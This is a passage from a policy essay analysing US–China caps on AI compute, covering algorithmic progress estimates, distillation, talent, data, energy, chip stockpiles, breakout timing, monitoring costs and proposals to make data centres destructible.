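Suppose the leader's software improves tenfold a year and diffusion closes 10% of the gap, measured in powers of ten, each month. If e is 0.5, the leader's software advantage settles at a factor of about 1.8 with a 2:1 compute ratio and about 3.7 with a 10:1 ratio. These leads are small compared with those in the table above. But if AI made research ten times as fast and methods still spread at the old rate, the lead at 2:1 would rise to a factor of about 280, so diffusion protects the follower only if it speeds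 up along with research.

An agreement could speed up the diffusion of algorithms by requiring publication. Plan A would let companies develop new algorithms but make them publish the results. If both countries could use every improvement immediately, they would have the same software, and the compute ratio would be the only difference left. This works while both sides comply, but a government preparing to break the agreement would keep its best methods secret, so diffusion would weaken when the other side most needed it.

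Diminishing returns also help the follower, because the leader has to solve the hard problems first. The formula already includes diminishing returns through d, and they stop a lead from growing only when r is below 1.

Negotiators have the most control over research compute, and Tadepalli's argument makes it an attractive target for regulation. The pace of research depends on how many chips a country uses for research, which can differ greatly from how many it owns. If the United States has 100 units of compute and uses 10% for research, while China has 10 and uses half, the research ratio is 2:1. Limiting each country to 5 units for research would reduce the ratio to 1:1 without taking any chips from the United States.

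Such a rule would be hard to check because the chips used to answer customers' questions can also run automated AI researchers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how a developer divides its compute and describes a plan to give outside evaluators access to internal data. Two rival governments would need much stronger proof than a company's own figures, but the proposal at least identifies what inspectors should measure.

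### Which ratios look tolerable

A 10:1 ratio looks tolerable for China if r is around 0.5 or lower and methods keep spreading, because the software lead would be no larger than the lead in chips. If r is near 0.8 and methods spread little, 10:1 becomes very dangerous over time, while 2:1 produces a moderate lead that grows slowly enough for the follower to notice. Above r = 1, even 2:1 looks intolerable without limits on research. A ratio of 1.1:1 might still be acceptable if the leader could not do anything decisive in the few weeks before its rival caught up.

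The evidence does not establish which of these cases is correct. METR's findings make a low r harder to assume, while the studies of experiments give good reasons to doubt that software progress could keep accelerating under fixed compute. A government offered the smaller share cannot safely assume that r will stay low for decades. China would therefore find a cap near today's ratio much easier to accept if the cap also limited research compute or required both countries to share their methods. The United States would have a similar concern about an equal cap, since a small hidden Chinese advantage in research could also grow.

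Grieco expected states to be more sensitive to relative gains when a rival could turn them into further strength in the same field. A lead in most weapons does little to produce a larger one. If one country has 1,100 tanks and another has 1,000, and both stop production, the lead will still be 10% in ten years, because tanks can't be used to design better tanks. The United States has about six times as many nuclear warheads as China, but China can still destroy American cities. With r = 1 and no diffusion, a 2:1 lead in research compute could become a 57-fold lead in software while both countries obeyed the cap. A Chinese planner could therefore reasonably refuse a 2:1 ratio in compute while accepting the 6:1 ratio in warheads.

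## Competition in algorithms, talent, data and energy under a cap

Automated research is only one way a software lead can grow while the chip ratio stays fixed. A cap on chips also leaves both countries free to hire researchers, collect better data and build power stations, much as the great powers turned to cruisers after limiting battleships in 1922.

Analysts combine hardware and methods in a measure called effective compute:

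effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency.

Algorithmic efficiency rises when better algorithms or data reduce the calculation needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method does the same job with a third of the calculation, efficiency triples. Here a cap holds China to one third of American compute:

| | United States | China | Effective ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
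| Same methods | 300 × 1 = 300 | 100 × 1 = 100 | 3:1 |
| China triples its efficiency | 300 × 1 = 300 | 100 × 3 = 300 | 1:1 |
| The United States copies the methods | 300 × 3 = 900 | 100 × 3 = 300 | 3:1 |

If a cap allows the United States three times as much compute as China, and China discovers algorithms that are three times as efficient, China matches the United States in effective compute until the United States copies its methods. Both countries then have three times the effective compute they started with, and the ratio returns to 3:1. If the United States had made the discovery instead and kept it secret, the effective ratio would have been 9:1 with the same chips.

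### How fast methods improve

A state with fewer chips can keep up if its methods are far enough ahead. How far depends on the general rate of improvement, which researchers estimate very differently. Ho and colleagues' estimate of a threefold yearly gain covers the first stage of training, up to 2023. For all training, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* holds data and model size fixed and gives a much lower estimate of 1.6. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate, 16 to 60 times a year, based on a line fitted through the models of 2023–2025 that reached an existing capability with the least training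 compute.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Lead in methods that offsets 3:1 | Lead that offsets 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6× | 28 months | 59 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 3× | 12 months | 25 months |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 6 months | 12 months |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, upper figure | 60× | 3 months | 7 months |

The bottom row probably makes overtaking look too easy, because it describes how few resources developers need to reproduce something that already exists. It is more relevant to how quickly a follower can match last year's best model.

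Falling prices are an imperfect substitute for these estimates. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a study for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. Costs fall 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a score, slowing to about fivefold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower range of 5 to 10 times a year and adds that the best models are becoming more expensive to run.

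These are prices for running finished models, so they do not measure the computation needed to train one. Some of the fall in prices may come from cheaper chips or thinner profit margins, which would not help a country whose chip stock is frozen. The rest would matter a great deal under such a cap, because each permitted chip would do more useful work every year.

### Methods that work better at scale

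Under the simple formula, a new method helps everyone by the same factor. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this assumption by training small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Together the innovations cut the compute needed by a factor of about 8, less than the factor of 22 obtained by multiplying their separate effects. Most of them helped small and large models about equally, but the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grew from about 6 times to 26 times as training compute rose 30-fold.

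Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the training runs of 2023 and estimated a total algorithmic gain of 3,360 times since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and training data, both of which help more at larger scale. So the country with more chips may benefit more from a discovery even if both countries adopt it on the same day. If the transformer's advantage keeps growing at the measured rate, a 10:1 compute ratio between two countries using transformers is equivalent to a ratio of about 26:1 between two countries using LSTMs.

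The experiments used very small models, and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. The experiments also left out improvements in data and everything developers have learned about reinforcement learning since 2023. They are reasonable evidence that scale matters but weak evidence for any particular number.

A freeze would therefore slow algorithmic progress, though perhaps not by much. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its old methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the second model, so efficiency appears to have risen by a factor of 3.3. If the company had used the new methods with only 10^25 operations, the gain would have been a factor of 2.5. Davidson thinks this overstatement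 is small in practice because companies probably compare their methods every few months, before compute has grown much.

### How far Chinese models lag

The United States is ahead in inventing methods. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), American companies with large amounts of compute developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Chinese developers have done well at using less compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model with 4 × 10^24 operations, compared with a speculative estimate of 4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's earlier o1.

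Model performance reflects both chips and methods. On Epoch AI's capability index, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. The recent gap looks smaller for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI put their average lag behind the best closed models at four months in the first part of 2026. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that China's best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind by 3 December. Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

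If the leading developers' software improves tenfold a year and their training compute triples, their effective compute grows 30-fold a year. A lag of 93 days then corresponds to a gap in effective compute of about 2.4:1, and a lag of seven months to about 7:1. Both are smaller than the 10:1 gap in chips, possibly because Chinese developers get more from each chip or devote a larger share of their chips to a few flagship models.

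The true gap is probably wider than 93 days, because American companies keep stronger models in-house and developers can tune a model to do well on benchmarks. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leading American ones on key benchmarks. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) presented the release as a sign of how quickly the lead can shrink, but general benchmarks are a poor test of Amodei's estimate, which was specifically about cyber capabilities.

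### Training on a rival's outputs

Some of the closeness may come from distilling American models. In distillation, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers and so gets part of the benefit of the compute used to build the stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June the company made a similar accusation against Alibaba, and in September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

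The Chinese reply to accusations of distillation is that every developer does it. Tian Feng, a former head of the Chinese company SenseTime's research institute, told the state-run Global Times that the accusations were an attempt to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Anthropic agrees that distillation is a common and legitimate technique, but objects to competitors breaking its terms of service to do it. However, the Chinese developer ByteDance reportedly banned the distillation of rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*).

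How much distillation helps matters more for a cap than whether it is fair. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens (word fragments) were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into smaller "student" models, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. Smaller students perform worse. R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics test, while a student with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Developers still need to do their own large-scale reinforcement learning to build strong reasoning models. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation reduces a tenfold compute gap severalfold but does not close it. If distillation tripled China's efficiency, a 10:1 cap would work like one of about 3.3:1.

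Distillation works only while the stronger side lets people use its best models. American companies could keep those models to themselves, but they would lose revenue, and China has already threatened "countermeasures" if Washington tries to constrain Chinese models. Even if companies block suspicious accounts, developers can buy records of other people's conversations with a model, a practice that *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes as harder to stop. Licensed access might therefore be a useful side-payment, since the United States could withdraw it if China broke the cap.

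### Researchers

China educates more of the world's leading AI researchers than the United States does, but employs fewer of them. The research group MacroPolo studied authors at a leading AI conference in 2022. Of the top fifth, 47% had taken their first degree in China, but 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China. Of the top 2%, 57% worked in the United States and 12% in China. These figures are four years old, but American labs still pay more. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

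Extra talent can replace some missing chips. By Greenblatt's formula for the pace of research, a country with a third of its rival's research compute needs about 2.5 times as much useful labour to keep the same pace. With a tenth of the compute, it needs 6.6 times as much. China might reach 2.5 times over several years if more of its researchers came home. It could not reach 6.6 times with people alone, and AI systems that do research need chips too.

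### Data

Better data may account for much of what people call algorithmic progress, as Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Developers used to train on raw web pages. They now filter their data heavily, generate some of it with other models, and pay experts to write more. Two American data companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly, by Millidge's account, from AI developers. Epoch AI says that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning.

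Measured by spending, the United States leads in data for language models. China has a better starting position in data for robots. Chinese factories installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, but these robots produce useful training data only if someone records their operation.

Data can make up for missing chips while a cap holds. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of the original's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. DistilBERT was a small language model with narrow uses, so a thirtyfold saving is unlikely at the frontier. Generating data with a large model also takes chips, so the country with more compute has an advantage here too. Human experts can produce data without those chips, and China could pay for many more of them.

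### Electricity

China used more than 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, over twice as much as the United States, and it adds new generating capacity much faster. But this advantage does little for AI without chips. A million H100 chips, with their servers and cooling, would need about 1.4 gigawatts, or roughly 0.1% of China's electricity use.

Spare electricity lets China run less efficient hardware. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's CloudMatrix system had 1.7 times the processing power of a comparable Nvidia system and used about four times as much electricity. If a cap counted processing power and ignored energy use, China could fill its allowance with such machines and pay the higher electricity bill.

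A freeze on compute would generally favour the United States on energy. American developers struggle to get grid connections for new data centres, and a freeze would make that shortage much less important. China would keep its electricity surplus but could not use it to power more chips until the agreement allowed both countries to add them.

### Which state gains from the shift

A cap on compute shifts the worry about relative gains to other sources of advantage, such as better algorithms. If chips were frozen at 10:1 in the United States' favor, a secret threefold American lead in methods would raise the effective ratio to 30:1, while a threefold Chinese gain from distillation would lower it to about 3.3:1. Neither country can know in advance which of these will happen.

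A rival's lead in methods should usually cause less worry than a lead in chips. A tenfold gap in chips takes years to close. If methods improve tenfold a year, a three-month lead gives only a 1.8-fold advantage, and the follower can often copy the methods behind it.

At first China would probably expect to gain from the shift. Its main handicap would stop growing, and it could still catch up through the same channels. The United States could no longer respond to a Chinese breakthrough by building more data centres, which is its most reliable answer. It could still copy the breakthrough, especially from an open-weight model, and American companies do follow Chinese research. Epoch AI doubts that copying favours the poorer side as much as people assume, because ideas and researchers move in both directions and a new training run may take three months.

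The expectation reverses if the leading companies become more secretive or AI takes over more of the research. American advantages in research compute, pay and data would then contribute to a lead that China could neither see nor copy. If the Chinese government expected this, it would want any cap to cover more than chips.

### Limits on research

The research ban in the Institute's draft would keep a chip cap from weakening as algorithms improve, but enforcing it would require monitoring scientists as well as facilities. The ban would also stop work that makes AI cheaper and some of the work that makes it safer, since the two often use the same methods.

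Inspections of algorithm research might be less intrusive if they focused on large experiments. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an important method can look unimpressive in small experiments, so researchers may need large ones to recognise it. Inspectors could therefore leave most scientists alone, but they would miss improvements in data and any algorithm that works at small scale.

A ban would also lock in the United States' current lead in methods. China could no longer make up for its smaller share of chips by inventing better methods, and Tian's complaint about the ladder would be stronger. Beijing would probably ask for more chips in return.

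### Publication of methods

Plan A's publication rule would keep the two countries' methods level, but American companies would lose more from it because they have more secrets to give up. All companies would have less reason to pay for research that their competitors get free. A company that disclosed its methods only when it released a model would still be months ahead, so the rule would have to apply earlier.

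Publishing methods could leave a large gap in data, unless companies also had to share their data. Publication would also help everyone else, including anyone running a secret cluster. If published methods triple efficiency, a secret cluster of 1,000 chips can do what 3,000 did before. Disclosing methods only to the other government's inspectors would reduce this danger, but companies would then depend on a rival state to keep their secrets.

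### Ratios that adjust for efficiency

An agreement could instead set a ratio of effective compute and adjust the chip limits to maintain it. Under a 3:1 target, the United States might start with 300 units of compute and China with 100. If China then tripled its efficiency, either China would have to cut its compute to about 33 units or the United States could raise its own to 900. Raising the U.S. limit would defeat the purpose of a cap, but cutting China's would penalize it for a discovery and give it a strong reason to hide the next one.

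Inspectors would also need an agreed measure of efficiency, and none exists. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of models can appear to improve by 63% a year when compared with one older design and not at all when compared with another. Each government would argue for the measure that made its rival look more efficient.

Lowering both limits by the same factor every year would avoid penalising either side for its own discoveries, but negotiators would still have to choose the factor. After two years, an American limit of 300 would fall to 3 at Epoch AI's tenfold annual rate, but only to about 117 at Gundlach's annual rate of 1.6.

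## Chip stockpiles, chip factories and the speed of breakout

Better algorithms let a state do more with each permitted chip, but a state that breaks out of a cap can also use more chips. Two states that obey the same training limit may need very different amounts of time to build a decisive system once they stop obeying it. The slower state then has a reason to refuse the cap, even if it expects both to comply at first.

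### Limits on use, stocks and production

Under a limit on training, a country can own any number of chips and leave the spare ones idle or use them to run AI models for customers.

Scher and Thiergart write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that inspectors could start counting chips immediately if governments let them into the data centres. To check how the chips are used, inspectors would have to account for enough of their working hours that too few remained for a banned training run. Most of the technical methods in the study still need years of development. A limit on stocks also slows a breakout in a way that a limit on use does not.

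Some arithmetic shows how much. At 40% of its top speed, an H100 performs about 10^21 operations in a month. Suppose a decisive system takes 10^28 operations, or 10 million chip-months (a chip-month is one chip working for one month). A state that starts with S chips and adds P chips a month gets there after T months, where

S × T + P × T² ÷ 2 = chip-months needed.

The three states in this invented example all obey a training limit of 10^24 operations until the day they break out:

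| | Chips at the start | New chips a month | Months to reach 10 million chip-months | Months to reach 100 million chip-months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small stock, no factories | 1 million | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Idle chips, no factories | 3 million | 0 | 3.3 | 33 |
| Small stock, factories | 1 million | 500,000 | 4.6 | 18 |

Idle chips matter more than factories in a short breakout, but less in a long one. The state with 3 million chips stays ahead of the state with factories for the first eight months and then falls behind. The table overstates the benefit of factories because it leaves out any delay before new chips are put to use. If the first new chips arrived after three months, the 4.6-month figure would rise to 6.7 months.

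A country could also use the chips that serve customers for breakout, though negotiators can make them slower to convert to training. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that Plan A would put these chips in separate data centres with slow connections between processors, which would make training there extremely inefficient. Suppose a country has 10 million chips, of which 1 million can train models immediately and the rest need two months of rewiring. It would reach 10 million chip-months of training in 2.8 months, compared with one month if all the chips could train from the start.

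If a country had 10 million chips and inspectors missed 1.5% of them, as they might under Plan A, the 150,000 hidden chips would take more than five years to do the computing that the whole stock could do in a month. The chips that inspectors know about may therefore be the greater danger if nobody can stop their owner from using them.

### Which side could make more chips

The United States has access to far more chip factory capacity than China, but most of it is abroad. TSMC makes nearly all of the leading American-designed AI chips in Taiwan, though it has begun production in Arizona. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and the American company Micron makes much of the rest. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits on silicon. American AI companies still cannot get enough chips,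 according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank.

China makes more of its chips at home but has worse equipment. The House Select Committee that Moolenaar chairs says China still cannot make frontier AI chips in the quantity or quality it wants, and blames weak chip-making machinery. IFP, a Washington think tank, says Chinese production depends on foreign immersion lithography machines, an older kind of circuit printer than ASML's best, and on foreign high-bandwidth memory. Both organisations want tighter export controls, so they have some reason to stress these weaknesses. But the weaknesses are also the simplest explanation for why Chinese companies were so eager to buy H200s when Washington first allowed it.

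Peacetime capacity is a poor guide to capacity during a breakout. If the United States broke a cap, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would have to decide whether to keep supplying it, and China could try to cut off Taiwan by force. If only a tenth of the 500,000 monthly chips in the table came from factories on the country's own soil, losing the rest would increase the time needed to reach 100 million chip-months from 18 months to 46. China's factories would keep running under Chinese control, but they would gradually run short of spare parts and memory.

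The two governments would therefore disagree about how to count TSMC's factories. Chinese negotiators would want to count them as American, since American companies buy most of the AI chips they make. American negotiators could reply that factories within range of Chinese missiles are not a dependable reserve.

### Why the response window shrinks

A limit on use that lets stocks grow gets weaker with time, and Gan models how quickly. Two countries pause AI development, with the leader six months ahead. Capability runs from 0, for an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, for an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower then secretly resumes work while the leader stays where it is. Its progress comes from two sources:

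follower's speed = own research + δ × remaining gap.

The second term is diffusion. Gan sets δ at 10.6%, so copying closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month. Copying is fast at first and slows as less remains to copy. If the follower's own research ran at a constant speed a, it would close a gap G in

catch-up time = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a).

If copying starts out about four times as fast as the follower's own research, the follower takes 12 months to close a six-month lead after the leader halts. Gan defines the response window as this catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its programme. The restart time is zero in the main example.

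Compute doubles every six months during the pause. Because Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, each country's research capacity doubles every year. The gap in capability stays the same, but a follower that breaks out later has more chips to close it with. The time it needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two.

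If the agreement also froze chip stocks, research capacity would stop growing and the window would stay the same length unless algorithms improved. Gan's result is therefore a good argument for limiting chips and factories as well as training.

### How much monitoring the two countries would pay for

Gan then asks when each country would rather comply. Each scores 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. If one breaks out and the other keeps pausing, the first scores 3.2 and the second 0.6. If the second discovers the breakout in time, it resumes racing and both score 1. Breaking out is no longer worth the risk once the chance of timely discovery reaches (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1), or about 32%.

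A shorter window leaves less time for discovery, so inspectors must work harder to reach 32%. If m is the average number of discoveries a month that the monitoring would produce, the requirement is

m ≥ 0.383/window.

Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating and loses 27m to monitoring, so neither will accept an m above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. The two limits meet at a critical window of 6.89 months. With any shorter window, each country would lose more from adequate monitoring than it gains from cooperating.

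| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Score after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

Gan finds that cooperation between the two countries can last through month 18.9, though even before then a race is possible if each expects the other to cheat. By month 24 both would rather race and score 1. Cooperation can last only through month 10.9 if there is a two-month delay in restarting, or if compute doubles every three months. Halving the burden of monitoring lets cooperation last at least through month 31.8, while doubling it prevents cooperation from starting.

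The condition is too weak to give much reassurance to a government that thinks a successful breakout would end its country's independence. A 32% chance of discovery is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, but a breakout would still have a 68% chance of success. Even at the start of the pause, that chance would be 51% with the most monitoring that both countries would buy.

The dates are only illustrative, because Gan chose the payoffs and the price of monitoring without data, and took the six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgments. Compute in the model quadruples every year, whereas Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025. In Plan A itself, compute grows much more slowly during the pause, by between about 25% and 100% a year from 2034. Either growth rate would make the window shrink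 more slowly.

Gan also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss. In the main example, a follower that breaks out on the first day overtakes the leader if the leader waits out a 36-month pause. But after restarting, the leader still reaches the end of the scale first, in month 39.6, because its research is much faster. The breakout is decisive only if the follower can exploit its temporary lead.

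The result changes again if the risks are different. If governments believed the underlying scenario, in which an immediate race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader would at first rather be overtaken than restart the race, so its threat to restart would not deter anyone. Gan finds that safety research during the pause makes a race less deadly, so the threat becomes believable after about six months, but cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4.

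### What parity would mean for the leader

An equal cap would leave the United States much less time to respond to a Chinese breakout. Gan finds that a follower six months behind the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it has as much compute as the leader. Deterring that follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

Intermediate ratios follow from the formula that Gan gives for a follower that relies entirely on its own research. For a six-month lag, a compute ratio of r to 1, and a breakout d months into the pause, it becomes

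catch-up time = 17.3 × ln(1 + 0.293 × √r × 2^(−d/12)).

| Compute ratio | Catch-up time at the start (months) | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:1 | 11.3 | 6.6 | 3.6 |
| 4:1 | 8.0 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| 2:1 | 6.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1:1 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

Copying would shorten all of these times. At Gan's price for monitoring, an agreement with a 10:1 ratio could last about 11 months and one at 4:1 about three months, but one at 2:1 or parity could not begin.

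An American government could therefore oppose parity even if it did not care about rank. By Gan's numbers, Washington would need a capability lead of at least 11.6 months to accept parity, but Chinese models have recently trailed by about three to seven months. Cheaper monitoring looks like an easier way to make parity acceptable. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would fall to 3.45 months. The 4.4 months available at parity would then be enough at first, but not for long unless compute stopped growing.

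If the two countries were equal in capability as well, a secret programme would take the lead on its first day, and cooperation would depend on how large a lead is decisive. Gan finds that cooperation lasts through month 12.4 if a decisive lead takes 12 months of full-speed progress, and that it never starts if a decisive lead takes only six.

A large American lead also makes China more tempted to cheat. In the main example, each country would end up with half of the control over AI after a race. If the United States could expect 55% instead, China would gain less from cooperating and more from a successful breakout, and the last date for cooperation would move from month 18.9 to month 10.8. At 60%, it would be month 2.9. If China could expect 55%, cooperation would last until month 25.7. Negotiators who keep the chip ratio high to preserve the time Washington has to respond may therefore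 have to give China more elsewhere, such as a guaranteed share of the benefits of AI.

### Making new compute destructible

Plan A's 100-fold growth in compute by 2033 would also speed up a breakout. To counter this, the AI Futures Project proposes building the new data centres where the rival can destroy them, which it calls mutually assured compute destruction.

Kokotajlo described two methods to Lawfare. In the first, both governments would hold kill switches for the new data centres. The second is a backup in case someone had sabotaged the switches. The United States would build its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. In a conflict, each side could quickly seize the other's chips, so the owners would destroy them first. Forethought adds a third method, in which each country's chips would stop working without regular encrypted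 messages from the other.

Each country would also keep a reserve that its rival could not destroy, about as large as its holdings before the deal. If the agreement collapsed, both would use these reserves, and any race would proceed at roughly its earlier speed.

The time this would save depends on how much faster research goes with more compute. Kokotajlo guessed that ten times the compute makes research about three times as fast, less than the fivefold figure that Forethought attributes to the group. On Kokotajlo's guess, a runaway improvement that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040. A reader replied to Forethought that some steps, such as a week-long experiment, take a fixed time however many chips are available. That is a good reason to doubt the shortest estimates, but even five weeks is far shorter than Gan's critical window.

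Destroying everything outside the reserves would also change the ratio of American to Chinese compute. According to Forethought, the American lead would have shrunk to about 2:1 by 2040, but the reserves would still be at 10:1, so the destruction would take China from about half of American compute back to a tenth.

This is a hard trade-off for China. If the United States broke the deal in 2040, it might need four days to reach superintelligence. With half the compute and the same algorithms, China would get there less than two days later, but it would have almost no time to do anything else. If China destroyed the new data centres, the United States would need about a year and China more than three. China would gain a year in which to negotiate, threaten or attack, but would lose nearly all hope of keeping up.

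### Would either government destroy the data centres?

Forethought doubts that the threat would work. A government would first have to detect a violation within days, even though the violator could use millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the monitoring. It would then have to destroy the data centres before the violator could defend them or save copies of its best models elsewhere. A violation would also be harder to recognise than a missile launch, which shows up on radar, because experts might argue for a week about whether a training run was dangerous.

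Forethought worries most about whether either side would decide to carry out the threat. In nuclear deterrence, each side holds back because the other would retaliate. The same logic would discourage each side from destroying the other's data centres, because it would then lose its own. The violator might also rebuild quickly unless the attack destroyed its chip factories and robots too, and by then these could make up most of the economy. The attacker would have to accept certain and immediate losses to prevent a danger that was still a matter of judgment. Carrying out the threat would also put China further behind.

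Elections add to the difficulty, because a later president may not believe in the danger that justified the plan. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo used this concern to argue against a complete shutdown of AI development, which would have to survive many changes of government. The concern also counts against destructible compute, because the threat to destroy it has to remain believable for as long as the stock keeps growing.

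Defending the idea to Lawfare, Kokotajlo called it a last resort and said that Plan A could do without it, at greater risk. He argued that if the agreement collapsed, frightened governments might fire missiles at each other's data centres anyway, and that a prepared way to destroy the data centres would be less likely to start a world war. This is a reasonable case for having the switches, but it does not answer Forethought's objection that neither government may be willing to use them.

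Forethought suggests letting reliable AI systems destroy the data centres automatically when they detect a violation. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could wreck both economies. Automatic destruction would also be hard to reconcile with the Trump–Xi understanding on human involvement.

The accumulated compute is also a relative-gains problem for Washington. Under Plan A, China would nearly catch up in chips and gain access to all published algorithms. If the deal failed and nobody destroyed anything, China would start the new race from a much stronger position than it has today. Even after such destruction, China would keep what it had learned about algorithms and probably about making chips. Forethought thinks this could end in Chinese dominance, though it judges that Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance.

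Freezing hardware first, as Forethought prefers, would leave much less new compute to destroy. It would also largely fix the ratio of US to Chinese compute at its level on the day the freeze began, so each government would have a strong interest in choosing the date.

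## Expected compute growth and the best moment to freeze a ratio

A government has most reason to freeze the ratio of US to Chinese compute when it expects the ratio to move against it. China makes a relative gain if the frozen ratio is lower than the one it expects without a deal, and the United States does if it is higher than the one it expects. Both can therefore gain from the same freeze, each measured against its own forecast, if each expects to lose ground without a deal.

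Suppose the ratio of American to Chinese compute is 10:1 today. If the United States expects Chinese factories to bring it down to 6:1, and China expects American companies to push it up to 15:1, then freezing it anywhere between 6:1 and 15:1 suits both, including at today's level. If instead the United States expects 15:1 and China expects 6:1, the United States wants a ratio above 15:1 and China wants one below 6:1, so no ratio suits both. If both expect 12:1, any other ratio is a relative loss for one of them. A government that also values a lower risk of losing control of AI would accept a somewhat worse ratio, so a deal could still be possible if each side is a little optimistic about how the ratio will change.

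Better information does not always help. Two pessimistic governments might sign a freeze at 10:1, then learn from a shared and accurate forecast that the ratio would otherwise have risen to 12:1. The United States would then see the freeze as a relative loss.

The two governments could also both gain from a freeze if they agree on the forecast but worry about different years. Suppose both expect the ratio to rise to 15:1 in 2028 and fall to 5:1 by 2036. A Chinese government afraid of an American breakthrough in 2028 would gain from a freeze at 10:1, and so would an American government planning for the 2030s. If Washington thought 2028 would be decisive and Beijing was planning for 2036, both would prefer to wait.

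### Where the ratio is heading

Most public forecasts cover chip production, and they point to a growing American lead until about 2028. McGuire wrote the best-known one, *China's AI Chip Deficit*, for the Council on Foreign Relations after the Trump administration announced H200 sales in December 2025. *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that Huawei would produce 5% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These estimates deliberately favor Huawei by assuming that it makes 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. With half as many chips, Huawei's output falls to 1% of Nvidia's by 2027. McGuire assumed that Nvidia would raise its output by 50% a year and that both companies would keep to their published plans for new chips. Under those plans, Nvidia's best chip goes from about five times as powerful as Huawei's to 17 times as powerful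 by late 2027.

A newer forecast from Epoch AI changes the number of chips more than the conclusion. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, which matches McGuire's generous figure, and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips would have the processing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, while Nvidia's own output that year would equal 23 million. Huawei's output would therefore be just under 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% within Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

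The main limit on Huawei's output is high-bandwidth memory, and the company has been using up a stock of foreign parts. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it has only Chinese memory. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory in 2028 as China made for it that year, its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

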